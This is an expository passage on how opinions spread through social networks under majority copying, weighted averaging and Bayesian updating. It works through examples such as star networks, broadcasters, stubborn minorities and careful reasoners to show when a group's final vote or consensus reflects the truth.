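The zeros for four and six neighbours depend on the rule for ties. In this model, people whose neighbours are evenly split toss a coin, which gradually breaks up wrong groups. If they returned to their private signals instead, a chain of people with wrong signals would stay wrong permanently. When everyone has four neighbours, endless chains of this kind exist whenever signals are wrong more than a third of the time.

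These thresholds are too low for a real hierarchy, because an infinite tree has no bottom level. Suppose each manager leads six people, and so has seven neighbours, and everyone updates simultaneously. As on the star, in the second round each team at the bottom copies the signal that its manager announced in the first, and the manager hears it back and announces it again in the third. Benjamini, Zakharov and Zhukovskii use this to show that if most of a person's neighbours have no one below them, that person's announcements repeat every two rounds from the start. The threshold for seven neighbours is only about 0.005, but even with δ = 0.1, 40% of the teams at the bottom are wrong in every second round, however long the discussion lasts.

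Extra links can remove the disagreement. In *Local majority dynamics on preferential attachment graphs* (Abdullah, Bode and Fountoulakis, 2015), each newcomer links to several existing members instead of one, which creates loops. In each round, everyone adopts the majority opinion among a few randomly chosen neighbours. If newcomers make five links and people consult five neighbours, everyone ends up right with high probability when signals are right more than about 77% of the time. With eleven of each, 58% is enough. The time needed grows like ln ln n, so it barely increases with the population n.

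### A correct vote and thousands of wrong teams

Suppose that in the 111,111-person company, δ is 0.1 and people speak one at a time. A manager on the lowest management level has eleven neighbours, the ten team members and the manager's own boss. By the same averaging as for the centre of a star, the manager's first announcement is wrong about 31% of the time. The team then copies it, and the boss can almost never reverse it.

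About 3,100 of the 10,000 teams at the bottom therefore end up wrong, and roughly 69% of the company is right. A company-wide vote would almost certainly choose the right answer, by a wider margin than the 60% to 40% expected before any discussion.

If each team decides for itself, discussion makes a wrong decision more likely. A secret ballot among the manager and the ten team members would give the wrong result about 25% of the time, compared with 31% after they have talked.

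The mistakes are also harder to notice. Before anyone speaks, the chance that all eleven people in a team are wrong is about one in 24,000, so there is probably no such team in the company. After the discussion, about 3,100 teams are entirely wrong. In each of them, the team members hear only a manager who agrees with them, and the manager hears ten people who agree and at most one who doesn't. Asking everyone in one team gives eleven identical answers that contain little more evidence than the manager's first announcement. Finding out what the company's majority thinks would require asking people in many teams.

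## When can a few people overturn a correct majority?

The 3,100 wrong teams in the company don't change the result of a vote, because each team is wrong for its own reasons. A vote in a large population fails only if a large share of people go wrong together, which can happen when most of them listen to the same few sources.

### Two people heard by everyone

Mossel and colleagues constructed a network of this kind for simultaneous updating. A small version with δ = 0.1 has 1,001 people, made up of two broadcasters and 333 households of three. Each household member hears both broadcasters and their two housemates, and counts their own last announcement as a fifth vote, so there are no ties. The broadcasters hear all 999 household members but not each other.

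In the first round, everyone announces their private signal. Suppose both broadcasters are wrong. In any household with at least one wrong signal, every member counts at least three wrong answers out of five, so the whole household announces the wrong answer in the second round. Only households with three right signals, which make up 0.6³, or 21.6%, of the total, announce the right answer. After that, each household's three matching announcements outnumber the broadcasters' two, so no household ever changes its answer.

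The broadcasters hear that about 60% of people were right in the first round, so they switch to the right answer in the second round. But by then 78% of households are unanimously wrong, and in the third round the broadcasters switch back to the wrong one.

| Signals of the two broadcasters | Chance | Households that end up right | Result of the vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 36% | 93.6% | right |
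| One right, one wrong | 48% | 64.8% | right |
| Both wrong | 16% | 21.6% | wrong |

The vote is wrong 16% of the time, and would be even with a billion people. Averaged over the three cases, discussion still raises the share of household members who are right from 60% to 68.3%.

The general construction has 1/(1/2 − δ) broadcasters, and each household has one more member than that. If signals are right 80% of the time, this means five broadcasters and households of six. The probability that all five broadcasters are wrong is only 1 in 3,125, but it doesn't shrink as the population grows.

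The broadcasters are so powerful because they announce their signals before hearing anyone else. If people spoke one at a time, each broadcaster would usually hear hundreds of others first, as the centre of a star network would.

### Eighteen people who agree

The two broadcasters also needed wrong signals in most households. *Dynamic Monopolies of Constant Size* (Berger, 2001) constructs arbitrarily large networks in which 18 people who agree convert everyone else, even if everyone else starts with the opposite answer. People update simultaneously and keep their current opinion in a tie.

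The network has a core of 19 people, including the 18, and a block of fewer than 30 others. Berger copies the block as many times as needed. People in a block have ties only to the core and to one another, so every copy behaves the same way, and adding copies doesn't slow the process.

After the first update, about three quarters of each block has adopted the answer of the 18, while 15 of the 18 have given it up because the blocks they listen to outnumber them. After the second update, all 18 are back to their original answer and the nineteenth core member has joined them, but most of each block has switched away again. People keep switching back and forth in this way, but every two updates a few more adopt the answer for good. Berger proves that a person does so once at least half of their neighbours hold it permanently. After 20 updates, everyone holds it permanently.

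With δ = 0.1, the probability that all 18 people get wrong signals is about 1 in 14.5 million, whether the network has a thousand people or ten billion. Wrong signals elsewhere can only help them overturn a correct majority, because copying the majority is monotone. Berger also gives a version with 36 people that works however people handle ties.

The core members need at least as many ties in total as the number of people they convert for good. This follows from the score that Tamuz and Tessler use for simultaneous updating, which counts mismatches between people's announcements and what their neighbours announced one round earlier. Suppose a small group holds one answer, everyone else holds the other, and everyone has an odd number of neighbours. The score then starts no higher than the group's total number of ties. It falls by at least one whenever somebody announces something different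 from what they announced two rounds before, which must happen at least once for each person the group converts for good. Eighteen people with eleven neighbours each can therefore convert at most 198 others. Berger's core has no such fixed limit because its number of ties grows with the number of blocks.

Tamuz and Tessler use the same score to show that no finite group can convert an infinite network in which everyone has finitely many neighbours.

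Less dramatic reversals are possible in all but a handful of networks when people all start with a public opinion and then update one at a time. For each of these networks, Auletta, Caragiannis and colleagues (2014) show in *Minority Becomes Majority in Social Networks* that the initial majority can lose from at least one starting pattern. Deciding whether a minority of at most a quarter of the population can win in a given network is NP-hard, so there is probably no fast method that works for every large network. But a starting pattern that lets the minority win may be extremely unlikely when signals are independent, so we can infer little from its existence about how often a crowd goes wrong.

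### A clique hidden in a sparse network

When people speak one at a time, a group can mislead everybody without hearing much from the rest of the population. In an example by Feldman and colleagues, 10,000 people all know one another, and each also has 50 leaves, people with no other ties. The 510,000 people in this network have 198 neighbours on average, although 98% of them have exactly one.

The first member of the clique to speak almost always does so before any of their own leaves, and so announces their private signal. The next member has heard that announcement and probably none from their own leaves, so they copy it. By the time the hundredth member speaks, the 99 others who have spoken in the clique agree, while an average of only 0.5 of the hundredth member's own leaves have spoken. The first signal spreads through the clique much faster than the leaves can contradict it, and the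 leaves then copy the clique.

Feldman and colleagues prove that everyone ends up wrong with probability at least 1/6 − δ/3, which is 13% for δ = 0.1. This bound is cautious because the first clique member speaks before all of their leaves 99.5% of the time, and the second does so about 99% of the time. After that, the leaves almost never speak early enough to change the outcome. The whole population therefore repeats the first clique member's signal in more than 98% of runs and is wrong in about 39%, nearly the same as in the complete network.

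About 250,000 leaves speak before their clique member does, and they all announce their private signals. On a random network, that many independent announcements would make a correct consensus almost certain. Here each one reaches only one person, who also hears thousands of others. So independent announcements must be numerous and also make up a good share of what others hear.

The example also shows that a low average degree does not guarantee a correct majority even early on. In very large networks of this kind, the wrong answer can already have a majority after about ten turns per person.

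### When many people share every position

In the network with two broadcasters, only two people occupy the decisive position. Mossel and colleagues proved that, under simultaneous updating, a vote can fail with a fixed probability in arbitrarily large populations only if some position has few occupants.

They say that two people have the same social type if one could take the other's place, with everyone else rearranged as necessary, without changing who is linked to whom. On a ring, everyone has the same type. The leaves of a star share one type, and the centre has a type to itself. If m is the number of people in the smallest type, then after any number of rounds

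$$\Pr(\text{the vote is wrong})\;\le\;C\exp\!\left(-C\,\frac{2\delta\,\ln m}{\ln\!\left(1/2\delta\right)}\right)$$

where C is a constant that doesn't depend on the network. The formula contains 2δ because Mossel and colleagues measure the accuracy advantage as the gap between the chances of being right and wrong, which is twice the δ used here.

The bound slowly approaches zero as m grows. The paper doesn't give a value for C. If C were 1 and δ were 0.1, the smallest type would have to be about 260 times as large to halve the bound. Under the same condition, the share of people who end up right is also very unlikely to fall noticeably below 1/2 + δ.

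The proof uses the earlier observation that, as signals become more accurate, the vote's accuracy rises at a rate equal to the expected number of pivotal signals. People of the same type are equally likely to have a pivotal signal, so if one person's signal is pivotal fairly often, the same is true of at least m people, and the expected number is large. If no signal is pivotal often, a theorem by Kalai and Mossel shows that a great many must be pivotal occasionally. In either case, the expected number is at least a constant times ln m multiplied by the chance that the vote is wrong. That chance therefore shrinks exponentially as signal accuracy rises from 1/2 to 1/2 + δ, and faster when m is large.

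The theorem covers any updating rule and any voting system that are monotone and treat the two answers alike, including an electoral college if its districts are similar enough. It doesn't cover one-at-a-time updating. In the complete network, for example, everyone has the same type, but the vote is wrong 40% of the time when δ = 0.1 because the random order gives the first speaker a unique position.

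A network can also reach a correct consensus with much less symmetry. In a large random network, typically no two people have exactly the same position, so m is 1 and the theorem gives no guarantee, but simultaneous updating still leads to a correct consensus on many such networks. The theorem also gives no guarantee for real communities, where hardly anyone's ties match another person's exactly. It is more useful for identifying risky positions, which are those that few people share and many people listen to. Hubs pose a similar problem when people average degrees of belief instead of copying answers.

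### Recovering the truth from the final opinions

The final opinions may reveal the truth even when the majority is wrong. In the network with two broadcasters, a correct majority includes about 65% or 94% of people, and a wrong majority about 78%. Someone who knows the network and δ, and sees a majority of 78%, should therefore believe the minority. With 1,001 people, chance occasionally makes it hard to tell a 65% majority from a 78% one, but in a much larger population it practically never does. In Berger's networks, no one can recover the truth from the final opinions when the 18 are wrong, because everyone gives the same wrong answer.

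Tamuz and Tessler proved their main result on recovering the truth for infinite networks with only finitely many kinds of position, in which nobody has more than d neighbours. The networks must also spread out slowly. If $n_r$ is the number of people exactly r links away from some person, the condition is

$$\sum_{r=0}^{\infty} n_r\left(\frac{d-1}{d+1}\right)^{r}<\infty$$

A square grid easily satisfies this condition because only 4r people are r links away from any given person. The infinite tree in which everyone has three neighbours narrowly fails it, because the number of people doubles with each additional link while the weight halves.

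On networks that meet these conditions, the truth can be recovered with certainty for any δ above zero, whether people update simultaneously or one at a time. The method is to poll people who live very far apart:

1. Up to any fixed time, widely separated people have almost certainly been influenced by different signals, so their announcements are practically independent.
2. Each of these announcements is right with probability at least 1/2 + δ, so the majority of a large enough sample is almost certainly right. With δ = 0.1, a sample of 101 people is wrong about 2% of the time.
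3. The slow-spreading condition limits how often anyone can change their mind. On a square grid where people also count their own opinion, the limit is 375 times per person under one-at-a-time updating, however large the grid. After a long enough time, everyone in the sample has therefore almost certainly settled.

So the sample's final opinions indicate the truth. The proof does not cover a count of the whole population, which might include large groups that all follow the same few people.

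Tamuz and Tessler's proof for large finite networks needs much more accurate signals. It relies on neighbourhoods where everyone starts with the right answer, so that nobody outside can ever change the mind of the person in the middle. Such a neighbourhood may contain 1,013 people in an irregular network that spreads out no faster than a square grid and where people hear at most five opinions, including their own. The proof then works only if signals are right more than about 99.95% of the time. They conjecture that any δ above zero is enough if nobody has more than a fixed number of neighbours.

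### People who never change their minds

So far everyone has been willing to change their announcement. If the two broadcasters instead always announce the wrong answer, the majority ends up wrong every time, because 78% of households announce it too in the second round. In a complete network of 1,001 people who update simultaneously, it would take about 167 such people, a sixth of the population, to overcome everyone else's signals, which are 60% accurate.

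*Opinion Dynamics* reports that in real and artificial networks, an elite about as large as the square root of the number of links can control the vote if its members never change their opinions and those opinions count about double. If the elite can change their minds too, their opinions may need as much as eight times the normal weight. In a network of a million people with 100 neighbours each, such an elite would have about 7,000 members, or 0.7% of the population.

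Out and Zehmakan (2021), in *Majority Vote in Social Networks*, also find that a very small set of well-connected people can decide the outcome in real networks. They propose that ordinary people defend against this by making random friends or being more stubborn. If each household member also heard 20 random friends, about 71% of household members would hear a correct majority before the second round, even with both broadcasters wrong, and the right answer would win.

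### Leaders on both sides

Braha and de Aguiar study committed leaders on both sides of a question. Their voters, unlike people who follow majority dynamics, have no private signals, so the truth enters the discussion only through the leaders who support it. On each turn, a voter picks a random contact, either a leader or another voter, and copies that contact's opinion or, with some fixed probability, adopts the opposite one. Because the leaders never change their opinions, the process doesn't stabilise, and the results describe its long-run behaviour.

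Suppose everyone can meet everyone, three leaders support the right answer and two the wrong one, and nobody ever takes the opposite view. In the long run, each voter is right 60% of the time. But the correlation between any two votes is 1/6, however many voters there are, so the majority of a very large electorate is right only 69% of the time. If 1,001 voters each listened only to the leaders, each would still be right 60% of the time, but their votes would be independent, and the majority would be wrong less than once in a billion times.

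Contrarian responses make a correct majority even less likely. If voters take the opposite view 1% of the time, then in an electorate of 1,001 the typical voter is right 52% of the time and the majority about 58%. With a million voters, both figures are within half a percentage point of 50%. In such a large electorate, a voter almost never meets one of the five leaders, while every contrarian response reduces any lead the right answer has gained. Braha and de Aguiar prove that any fixed rate of contrarian responses pushes both figures toward 50% as the electorate grows, provided voters still copy more often than they oppose.

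They also simulated 501 voters with about eight neighbours each on several kinds of network, where every voter could also hear the leaders:

- On random networks, the majority was about as accurate as when everyone can meet everyone, once they had adjusted the leaders' strength for the smaller number of contacts.
- On hub-dominated networks, votes were more strongly correlated and the majority was less accurate.
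- On a ring where each voter was linked to the four nearest people on either side, votes were less correlated and the majority was more accurate.
- On small-world networks, which start as such a ring and then redirect a few links at random, the majority was also more accurate than on random networks. The advantage shrank as the share of redirected links rose from 1% to 20%.

On all four, the majority after the discussion was more accurate than a single voter, but less accurate than if the voters had listened only to the leaders.

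The result about hubs doesn't hold for majority dynamics. On the hub-dominated trees that Bahrani and colleagues studied, people who update one at a time, each copying the majority of their contacts, reach a correct majority because a hub has usually heard many people before it first speaks. In Braha and de Aguiar's model, a hub copies one contact at random, so it is hardly better informed than anyone else, but many more people copy it.

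## Does announcing a degree of belief work better than announcing yes or no?

When people can announce only one of two answers, a farmer who is barely persuaded sounds the same as one who is certain, but a numerical estimate shows the difference. The statistician Morris DeGroot described the standard model of people sharing such estimates in *Reaching a Consensus* (1974). Each person starts with an estimate, such as a 60% chance that hybrid corn is better. In every round, everyone replaces their estimate with a weighted average of the estimates just announced, possibly including their own. The weights show how much attention a person gives each source, and they stay the same in every round.

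### Three people averaging

Golub and Jackson (2010) give a three-person example in *Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds*. Listening need not be mutual in this model. Ada gives equal weight to Ben and Cora, Ben listens only to Ada, and Cora listens only to Ben. Suppose their initial degrees of belief are 50%, 80% and 20%.

| Round | Ada | Ben | Cora |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50 | 80 | 20 |
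| 1 | 50 | 50 | 80 |
| 2 | 65 | 50 | 50 |
| 3 | 50 | 65 | 50 |
| 4 | 57.5 | 50 | 65 |
| 8 | 55.6 | 57.5 | 53.8 |
| Limit | 56 | 56 | 56 |

In every row, twice Ada's number plus twice Ben's plus Cora's is 280, apart from rounding. The total is still 280 once all three agree, so the consensus is 280/5, or 56%. It is therefore a weighted average of their starting numbers, with weights of 2/5 for Ada, 2/5 for Ben and 1/5 for Cora. Each person's weight is called their long-run influence.

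In general, a person's influence is the sum of their listeners' influence, each multiplied by the share of attention that listener pays them:

$$s_j=\sum_i s_i\,T_{ij}$$

Here T_ij is the weight that person i gives to person j, and the influences add up to 1. Only Ada listens to Cora, and she gives Cora half of her attention, so Cora has half as much influence as Ada. Ben gets the other half of Ada's attention and all of Cora's, so he has as much influence as Ada.

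If Cora listened only to Ada, the three would never settle. Ada would keep swapping numbers with the other two, like the centre and leaves of a star when everyone copies the majority simultaneously. Averaging always ends in consensus if people give some weight to their own number and a chain of listening leads from everyone to everyone else. Until everyone agrees, at least one person with the lowest number hears a higher one and at least one with the highest hears a lower one, so the gap between the extremes closes over time. Majority copying doesn't guarantee consensus, as the road blocks on a line showed.

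### When the consensus approaches the truth

Golub and Jackson assume that people's starting numbers are independent and right on average, with some random error in each. They prove that the consensus approaches the truth as the group grows if and only if the largest of any one person's influence shrinks to zero.

When all the errors have the same variance σ², the proof takes one line. The consensus is the average of the starting numbers weighted by influence, so its variance is σ² times the sum of the squared influences. If m is the largest influence, that sum is at least m² and at most m, since the influences add up to 1. Therefore

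$$m^2\sigma^2\;\le\;\text{variance of the consensus}\;\le\;m\,\sigma^2$$

and the variance vanishes exactly when m does.

If ties are mutual and people give equal weight to themselves and each neighbour, a person's influence is proportional to their number of neighbours plus one. On a ring of 1,001 people, everyone has 1/1,001 of the influence, and this share shrinks as the ring grows. On a star with 1,000 leaves, the centre has 1,001 shares and each leaf has two, so the centre has about a third of all influence. Adding leaves never brings the centre's influence below a third, so a star does not become reliable by growing.

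The centre is so influential because it receives far more attention than it gives to any one leaf. Even if the leaves gave it only 1% of their attention, it would have half the influence as long as it gave them only 1% of its own in total. Influence can also build up indirectly. Suppose people stand in a line, and each gives 90% of their attention to the person in front and 10% to the person behind, except that the first person keeps the 90% for themselves. The first person has about 89% of the influence, although only one other person listens to them directly.

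### The same networks under both rules

*Opinion Exchange Dynamics* (Mossel and Tamuz, 2014) compares averaging with majority copying by starting each person at 1 if their private signal is "yes" and at 0 if it is "no", then rounding the consensus to the nearer answer. Averaging then works like a vote weighted by each person's influence. For a given accuracy advantage and group size, this vote is most reliable when everyone has equal influence, which makes it equivalent to a secret ballot. So no network can make averaging more reliable than a secret ballot.

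The table compares the two rules for 1,001 people who all update at once, with δ = 0.1.

| Network | Averaging, then rounding | Copying the majority |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | everyone is right | everyone is right |
| Ring | everyone is right, eventually | about 66% of people are right |
| Star | everyone is wrong in 40% of runs | in 40% of runs, all leaves are wrong every other round |
| Two broadcasters and households of three | everyone is wrong in 16% of runs | 78% of households are wrong in 16% of runs |

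On the ring, averaging works better because no pair of neighbours can make a mistake permanent, but it is very slow. After 100 rounds, a person's number is on the right side of one half about 86% of the time. Disagreements between opposite sides of the ring shrink the slowest, taking about 84,000 rounds to fall to a third of their size.

Under averaging on the star, the centre has one third of the influence and the leaves share the rest. If the centre's signal is wrong and 60% of the leaves' signals are right, the right answer gets only 40% of the total influence. Majority copying does much better on the star if people speak one at a time, reaching a wrong consensus in about 1.2% of runs. Averaging would also work there if private signals were right more than 75% of the time, because the leaves could then outweigh a mistaken centre. Golub and Jackson's condition is therefore stricter than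 necessary for a yes-or-no question when signals are very accurate.

Both rules fail because of the two broadcasters. Each broadcaster has about a seventh of the influence, no matter how many households there are. When both broadcasters are wrong, only 43% of the total weight supports the right answer.

### Why averaging cannot amplify a lead

Passing averages through a network loses less information than copying the majority. If the people in the earlier example of six layers of listening passed on averages instead of verdicts, the last farmer would have the exact average of all 729 trials.

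But that average would be close to 60%, no matter how many trials went into it. A weighted average always lies between the lowest and highest numbers in it, so nobody can end up more confident than the most confident person was at the start. If everyone has the same influence, the group's average never changes, and further announcements only narrow the spread around it.

Suppose each of 1,001 farmers honestly reports a degree of belief after a trial that is right 60% of the time. The 601 whose trials favour hybrid corn say 60%, and the other 400 say 40%. If they average these beliefs, everyone ends at 52%. Someone who saw all the trials would put the odds in favour of hybrids at about 10³⁵ to 1, because independent pieces of evidence add up. Averaging treats them as repeated estimates of the same number. People who reason perfectly can avoid this mistake, but doing so takes more calculation.

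Majority copying amplifies a narrow lead among a person's neighbours, because each person rounds that lead to a full vote at every step. On an infinite tree where everyone has five neighbours and 15% of signals are wrong, *Efficient Bayesian Social Learning on Trees* (2011) gives an error of 2.7% after one round of majority copying. The error then falls doubly exponentially, meaning that the number of zeros after the decimal point grows exponentially with the number of rounds. If people on the same tree start from 0 or 1 and average instead, their values drift towards 85% and stay there.

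Mossel and Tamuz describe the voter model, in which each person announces yes or no and, in every round, copies one source chosen at random. The chance that a person is announcing "yes" is then exactly the number they would hold under averaging. Everyone eventually agrees, and the consensus is right with probability 1/2 + δ on every connected network, however large. People who average are more reliable only because they keep the number and round it once, at the end.

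A consensus of 52% is also fragile. If a shared fondness for the old seed lowered every farmer's starting number by three points, they would all settle at 49% and plant the wrong corn. The same shift would not affect majority copying, since farmers at 57% would still say "yes" and farmers at 37% would still say "no".

### When strength helps, and when it misleads

If some people have better evidence than others, announcing degrees of belief can correct a wrong majority. Suppose three farmers are 45% confident that hybrids are better, and two with strong evidence are 90% confident. They would reject hybrids in a vote, three to two, but if they average their degrees of belief with equal weights, all five become 63% confident. Averaging can also let two people who are confident and wrong overrule three who are hesitant and right, so it helps here only if the more confident people tend to be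 more accurate.

Becker, Guilbeault and Smith (2021), in *The Crowd Classification Problem*, work out when such reversals happen. They consider groups whose members average their estimates until they agree, then vote on whether the true value is above a threshold. The initial majority is reversed only if the threshold lies between the group's initial median and its final consensus. Otherwise the majority grows, whether or not it is right.

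Discussion can even improve a group's average estimate while making its vote worse. In an example from Becker and colleagues, a team can buy a database for $100,000 or build one, which would actually cost less. Before the discussion, the average estimate of the building cost is $132,500, and 60% of the team vote to buy. Afterwards the average falls to $120,000, closer to the true cost, but 80% vote to buy because two more people now estimate that building would cost over $100,000. Becker and colleagues conclude that groups that have to vote should form their opinions independently. Groups that can decide by their average estimate have more to gain from discussion.

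A very small amount of information about strength can be enough. Mossel and Tamuz present a variant of the voter model in which an opinion is either strong or weak, and everyone starts with a strong one. At each step, two randomly chosen neighbours compare opinions:

- If they disagree and both opinions are strong, both keep their answers but become weak.
- If they disagree and only one opinion is strong, the other person adopts that answer and stays weak.
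- If they disagree and both are weak, they pick one of the two answers at random and both adopt it.

Half the time they also trade places, so that opinions move around the network. Opposing strong opinions cancel one for one. If 601 people start with the right answer and 400 with the wrong one, 201 strong right opinions remain, and they convert everyone else. The initial majority therefore wins on any connected network, as reliably as in a secret ballot. Real conversations don't work quite like this, but the procedure shows that people can preserve the majority's answer without exchanging precise numbers.

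### When most people have no opinion yet

In DeGroot's model, everyone starts with an opinion expressed as a number. *Naïve Learning with Uninformed Agents* (Banerjee, Breza and colleagues, 2021) studies groups in which most people have never heard of the question. These people stay silent and, as in one-at-a-time updating, nobody counts them while they are silent. Once some of their neighbours have an opinion, they adopt the average of what those neighbours say, and from then on they average like everyone else.

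An informed person's influence now depends on how many others hear about the question from them first, so having many friends is less useful than having friends who haven't yet heard from anyone else. Their influence is approximately the share of all ties held by the people who are closer to them than to any other informed person.

In one example, 300 people stand in a ring, and eight of them, in two small clusters, start with an opinion. Three say 1 and five say 0, an average of 0.375. But the group settles near 0.75 if the clusters are far apart, and near 0.97 in another arrangement where they are close together. The people at the outer edges of the clusters spread their opinions around the ring, while those inside have only neighbors who already hold an opinion.

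Banerjee and colleagues also construct a network in which one person's opinion spreads to almost everyone, although nobody has more than three ties. Evenly spaced spokes connect the outermost branches of a tree to a huge ring around it. The few people who start with an opinion are almost certainly on the ring. Whoever is closest to a spoke gets their opinion into the tree first, and from there it quickly reaches all the other spokes. In a version with about 43 million people, neighbouring spokes are 438 people apart, but crossing the tree takes only about 32 steps. The same network would satisfy Golub and Jackson's condition if everyone started with an opinion.

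Real networks seem to be less extreme. Banerjee and colleagues simulated the process on maps of who gives advice to whom in 75 Indian villages, with about 216 households each on average. When they placed the first opinions at random, the final consensus varied as much as if 22.4% of those opinions had been missing. When 20 informed households came from only three areas of a village, the loss rose to 34.4%. Because the averaging was simulated, these figures do not show how villagers actually form beliefs.

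Copying the majority one at a time can waste far more information, because late speakers ignore their private signals once they hear that one opinion is ahead. In this model, the silent people have no private signals to ignore, and when two opinions meet, the result reflects both.

### Stubborn people and hostile ties

One stubborn person can exploit averaging much more easily than majority copying. On the complete network of 1,001 people, it took about 167 people who never change their minds to defeat simultaneous majority copying, but it takes only one to defeat averaging. Each round moves everyone else's number a thousandth of the way towards the stubborn person's, so the group is halfway there after about 700 rounds and keeps getting closer.

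A moderate attachment to one's own view can make the group wiser. Como, Fagnani and Proskurnikov (2025), in *Wisdom of Crowds Through Myopic Self-Confidence Adaptation*, calculate how much weight people should keep for themselves. The best choice makes the attention that a person gives to others proportional to

$$\pi_i\,\sigma_i^2$$

where π_i is the influence that the person's position would otherwise give them and σ_i² is the variance of their starting estimate. People in central positions and people with poor information should therefore listen more. On the star with 1,000 equally informed leaves, each leaf should give the centre only about a thousandth of its attention. Everyone then has equal influence, and the chance of a wrong consensus drops from 40% to less than one in a billion, though agreement takes thousands of rounds.

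Como and colleagues also prove that people reach this optimum if they take turns adjusting their self-confidence, even though each cares only about the accuracy of their own final estimate. But to calculate their adjustments, people need to know totals that depend on everyone else's position, accuracy and self-confidence.

Reweighting people's influence helps less when they share a bias. In *Susceptibility optimization for wisdom of crowds*, Tian, Sheng and colleagues (2026) study a version in which people are repeatedly drawn back to their starting estimates. If everyone errs in the same direction, giving all the influence to the least biased people produces the smallest error. If some err upwards and others downwards, the right weights can make the errors cancel. Choosing the weights in either case requires knowing people's biases, for instance from past questions with known answers.

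Some people also move their numbers away from those of people they distrust. Razaq and Altafini (2025), in *Wisdom of Crowds Effects under Antagonistic Interactions and Correlated Opinions*, represent this with negative weights. Depending on the pattern of hostile ties, the group may still reach a consensus that is right on average, or it may split into two camps with opposite numbers. In a split group, talking can make the final opinions vary less even though they are wrong, so each camp grows more convinced of its wrong number.

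## Would careful reasoners do better than people who copy the majority?

People who copy the majority give every announcement the same weight. Careful reasoners, whom economists call Bayesian after the rule of probability they apply, consider what each speaker must have known to make the announcement. They start with even odds that hybrid corn is better and multiply those odds by the strength of each new piece of evidence. If trials are right 60% of the time, a favourable result is 1.5 times as likely when hybrids are better as when they aren't, so it multiplies the odds by 1.5. Two favourable trials give odds of 2.25 to 1, or a 69% chance that hybrids are better, while a favourable and an unfavourable trial cancel out.

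After each round, the reasoner announces the more probable answer, or their private signal if the odds are even. To do this, they must know the whole network, how accurate everyone's signals are, and that everyone else reasons the same way.

### Three farmers in a line

Suppose Ada and Cora each hear only Ben, Ben hears both of them, and all three announce at once. Ada's signal is wrong, and the other two are right.

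| Round | Ada | Ben | Cora |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | wrong | right | right |
| 2 | wrong | right | right |
| 3 | right | right | right |

In round 2, Ada's signal conflicts with Ben's, so she falls back on her own. Ben announces the right answer again, which tells Ada something new. She learned his signal from his round 1 announcement, and she knows that he has since heard hers, which cancels his. His second announcement must therefore match Cora's signal. Ada now has two signals against her own, so she switches.

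By round 3, careful reasoners always announce the majority of the three signals. Majority copiers do too, sometimes a round earlier, unless Ben's signal differs from both Ada's and Cora's. When it does, as happens in 24% of runs when δ = 0.1, Ben keeps swapping answers with Ada and Cora forever.

A careful reasoner must also avoid counting evidence twice. Suppose all three trials are favourable and people announce degrees of belief. In round 2, Ben has combined the three trials and announces odds of 3.375 to 1, or 77%. Ada's own odds of 2.25 to 1 already include her trial and Ben's, so she divides those two out of Ben's odds, finds that Cora's trial contributed a factor of 1.5, and also arrives at 77%. If she instead treated Ben's odds as new evidence and multiplied them by her own, she would count both trials twice and reach 88%.

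She can only divide out what she can identify. Dasaratha and He (2026), in *Aggregative Efficiency of Bayesian Learning in Networks*, study people who each announce a degree of belief once. Suppose Ada speaks first, k people hear her and add their own evidence, and Dan hears those k people. If Dan also heard Ada, he could recover every signal. If he didn't, her signal is mixed into everything he hears, and the k announcements are worth only

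$$\frac{4k}{k+1}$$

independent signals. A thousand people who have all listened to Ada therefore tell Dan less than four independent strangers would. On maps of Facebook friendships at American universities, Dasaratha and He calculate that this kind of mixing would waste between 25% and 74% of the available signals. Simultaneous updating avoids the problem in this example, because the thousand people reveal their own signals in the first round, before they have heard Ada.

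### Can careful reasoners disagree forever?

The economist Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that two people who start from the same beliefs cannot "agree to disagree". If each knows the other's current degree of belief, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on without end, their degrees of belief must be equal. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis showed in 1982 that two people can reach this point by telling each other their beliefs a finite number of times. In 2003, Gale and Kariv extended the result to networks where people see only their neighbours' choices. In these networks, a person can settle on a different answer from a neighbour's only if that person finds both answers equally good.

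Mossel and Tamuz give a short proof that careful reasoners who announce their degrees of belief can't settle on different ones from their neighbours. Suppose two neighbours settle on 70% and 50%. The average of two different forecasts has a smaller expected squared error than the worse of the two. The person with the worse forecast knows both numbers and could have announced the average, so they weren't making the best use of what they knew.

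The process also ends, because each round can only rule out combinations of signals. Three farmers with yes-or-no signals have eight possible combinations, so each can change their announcement at most eight times, and all three finish within 24 rounds.

People can agree without having learned anything. Suppose hybrids are better only if a field is acid or wet, but not both. One farmer tests the acidity and the other tests the drainage, and each test is equally likely to come out either way. Both farmers will keep announcing a 50% chance that hybrids are better, although their two results together would settle the question.

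This failure happens only when each signal is uninformative on its own. Mossel and Tamuz prove that if signals are independent given the truth, and people agree on a degree of belief, they hold the same belief they would if they had all seen every signal. Careful reasoners would therefore become practically certain in the case where averaging left the 1,001 farmers at 52%.

Yes-or-no answers carry less information, so careful reasoners can agree on a wrong answer even when plenty of good evidence exists. Mossel, Sly and Tamuz (2012), in *Asymptotic Learning on Bayesian Social Networks*, describe a royal family of five who all hear one another. The public stand in a line, and each person hears all five royals and the people next to them. One royal hears one member of the public.

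Suppose all five royals have wrong yes-or-no signals, which happens 1% of the time when δ = 0.1. In round 2, each member of the public weighs five wrong signals against at most three right ones and announces the wrong answer. Everyone knows that everyone else would do this whatever their own signal was, so nobody learns anything more. The whole country stays wrong, regardless of its population.

### When yes-or-no announcements are enough

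Mossel, Sly and Tamuz prove that large networks of careful reasoners who update simultaneously avoid such errors under two conditions. Everyone must hear the people who hear them, and signals must vary continuously in strength, so that nobody's odds are ever exactly even. In connected networks of any shape, the probability that everyone ends up right then approaches 1 as the number of people grows, even if all the signals are weak.

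Majority copying has no such guarantee, and the difference is clearest in networks with hubs. In the network with two broadcasters and 333 households of three, majority copiers lose the vote if both broadcasters start out wrong. Careful reasoners would almost never lose it, even with signals of equal strength. Most households would still be misled in round 2, but by then the broadcasters have heard 999 independent signals, and they announce the right answer. They also recognise that their own mistake caused the households' swing, so it doesn't change their minds. The households know how much evidence the broadcasters now have, so they copy them in round 3. On a star, the leaves copy the centre in round 3 for the same reason.

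The proof first shows that everyone settles on the same answer, then uses the fact that people far apart in the network reach it almost independently. *Strategic Learning and the Topology of Social Networks* (Mossel, Sly and Tamuz, 2012) explains this with an infinite square grid. By some round T, any particular person has almost certainly settled. Two people more than 2T links apart cannot yet have been influenced by any of the same signals, so their answers are independent given the truth. Yet those answers almost always match, which is possible only if each is almost certain in advance. Since signals favour the truth, the near-certain answer is the right one.

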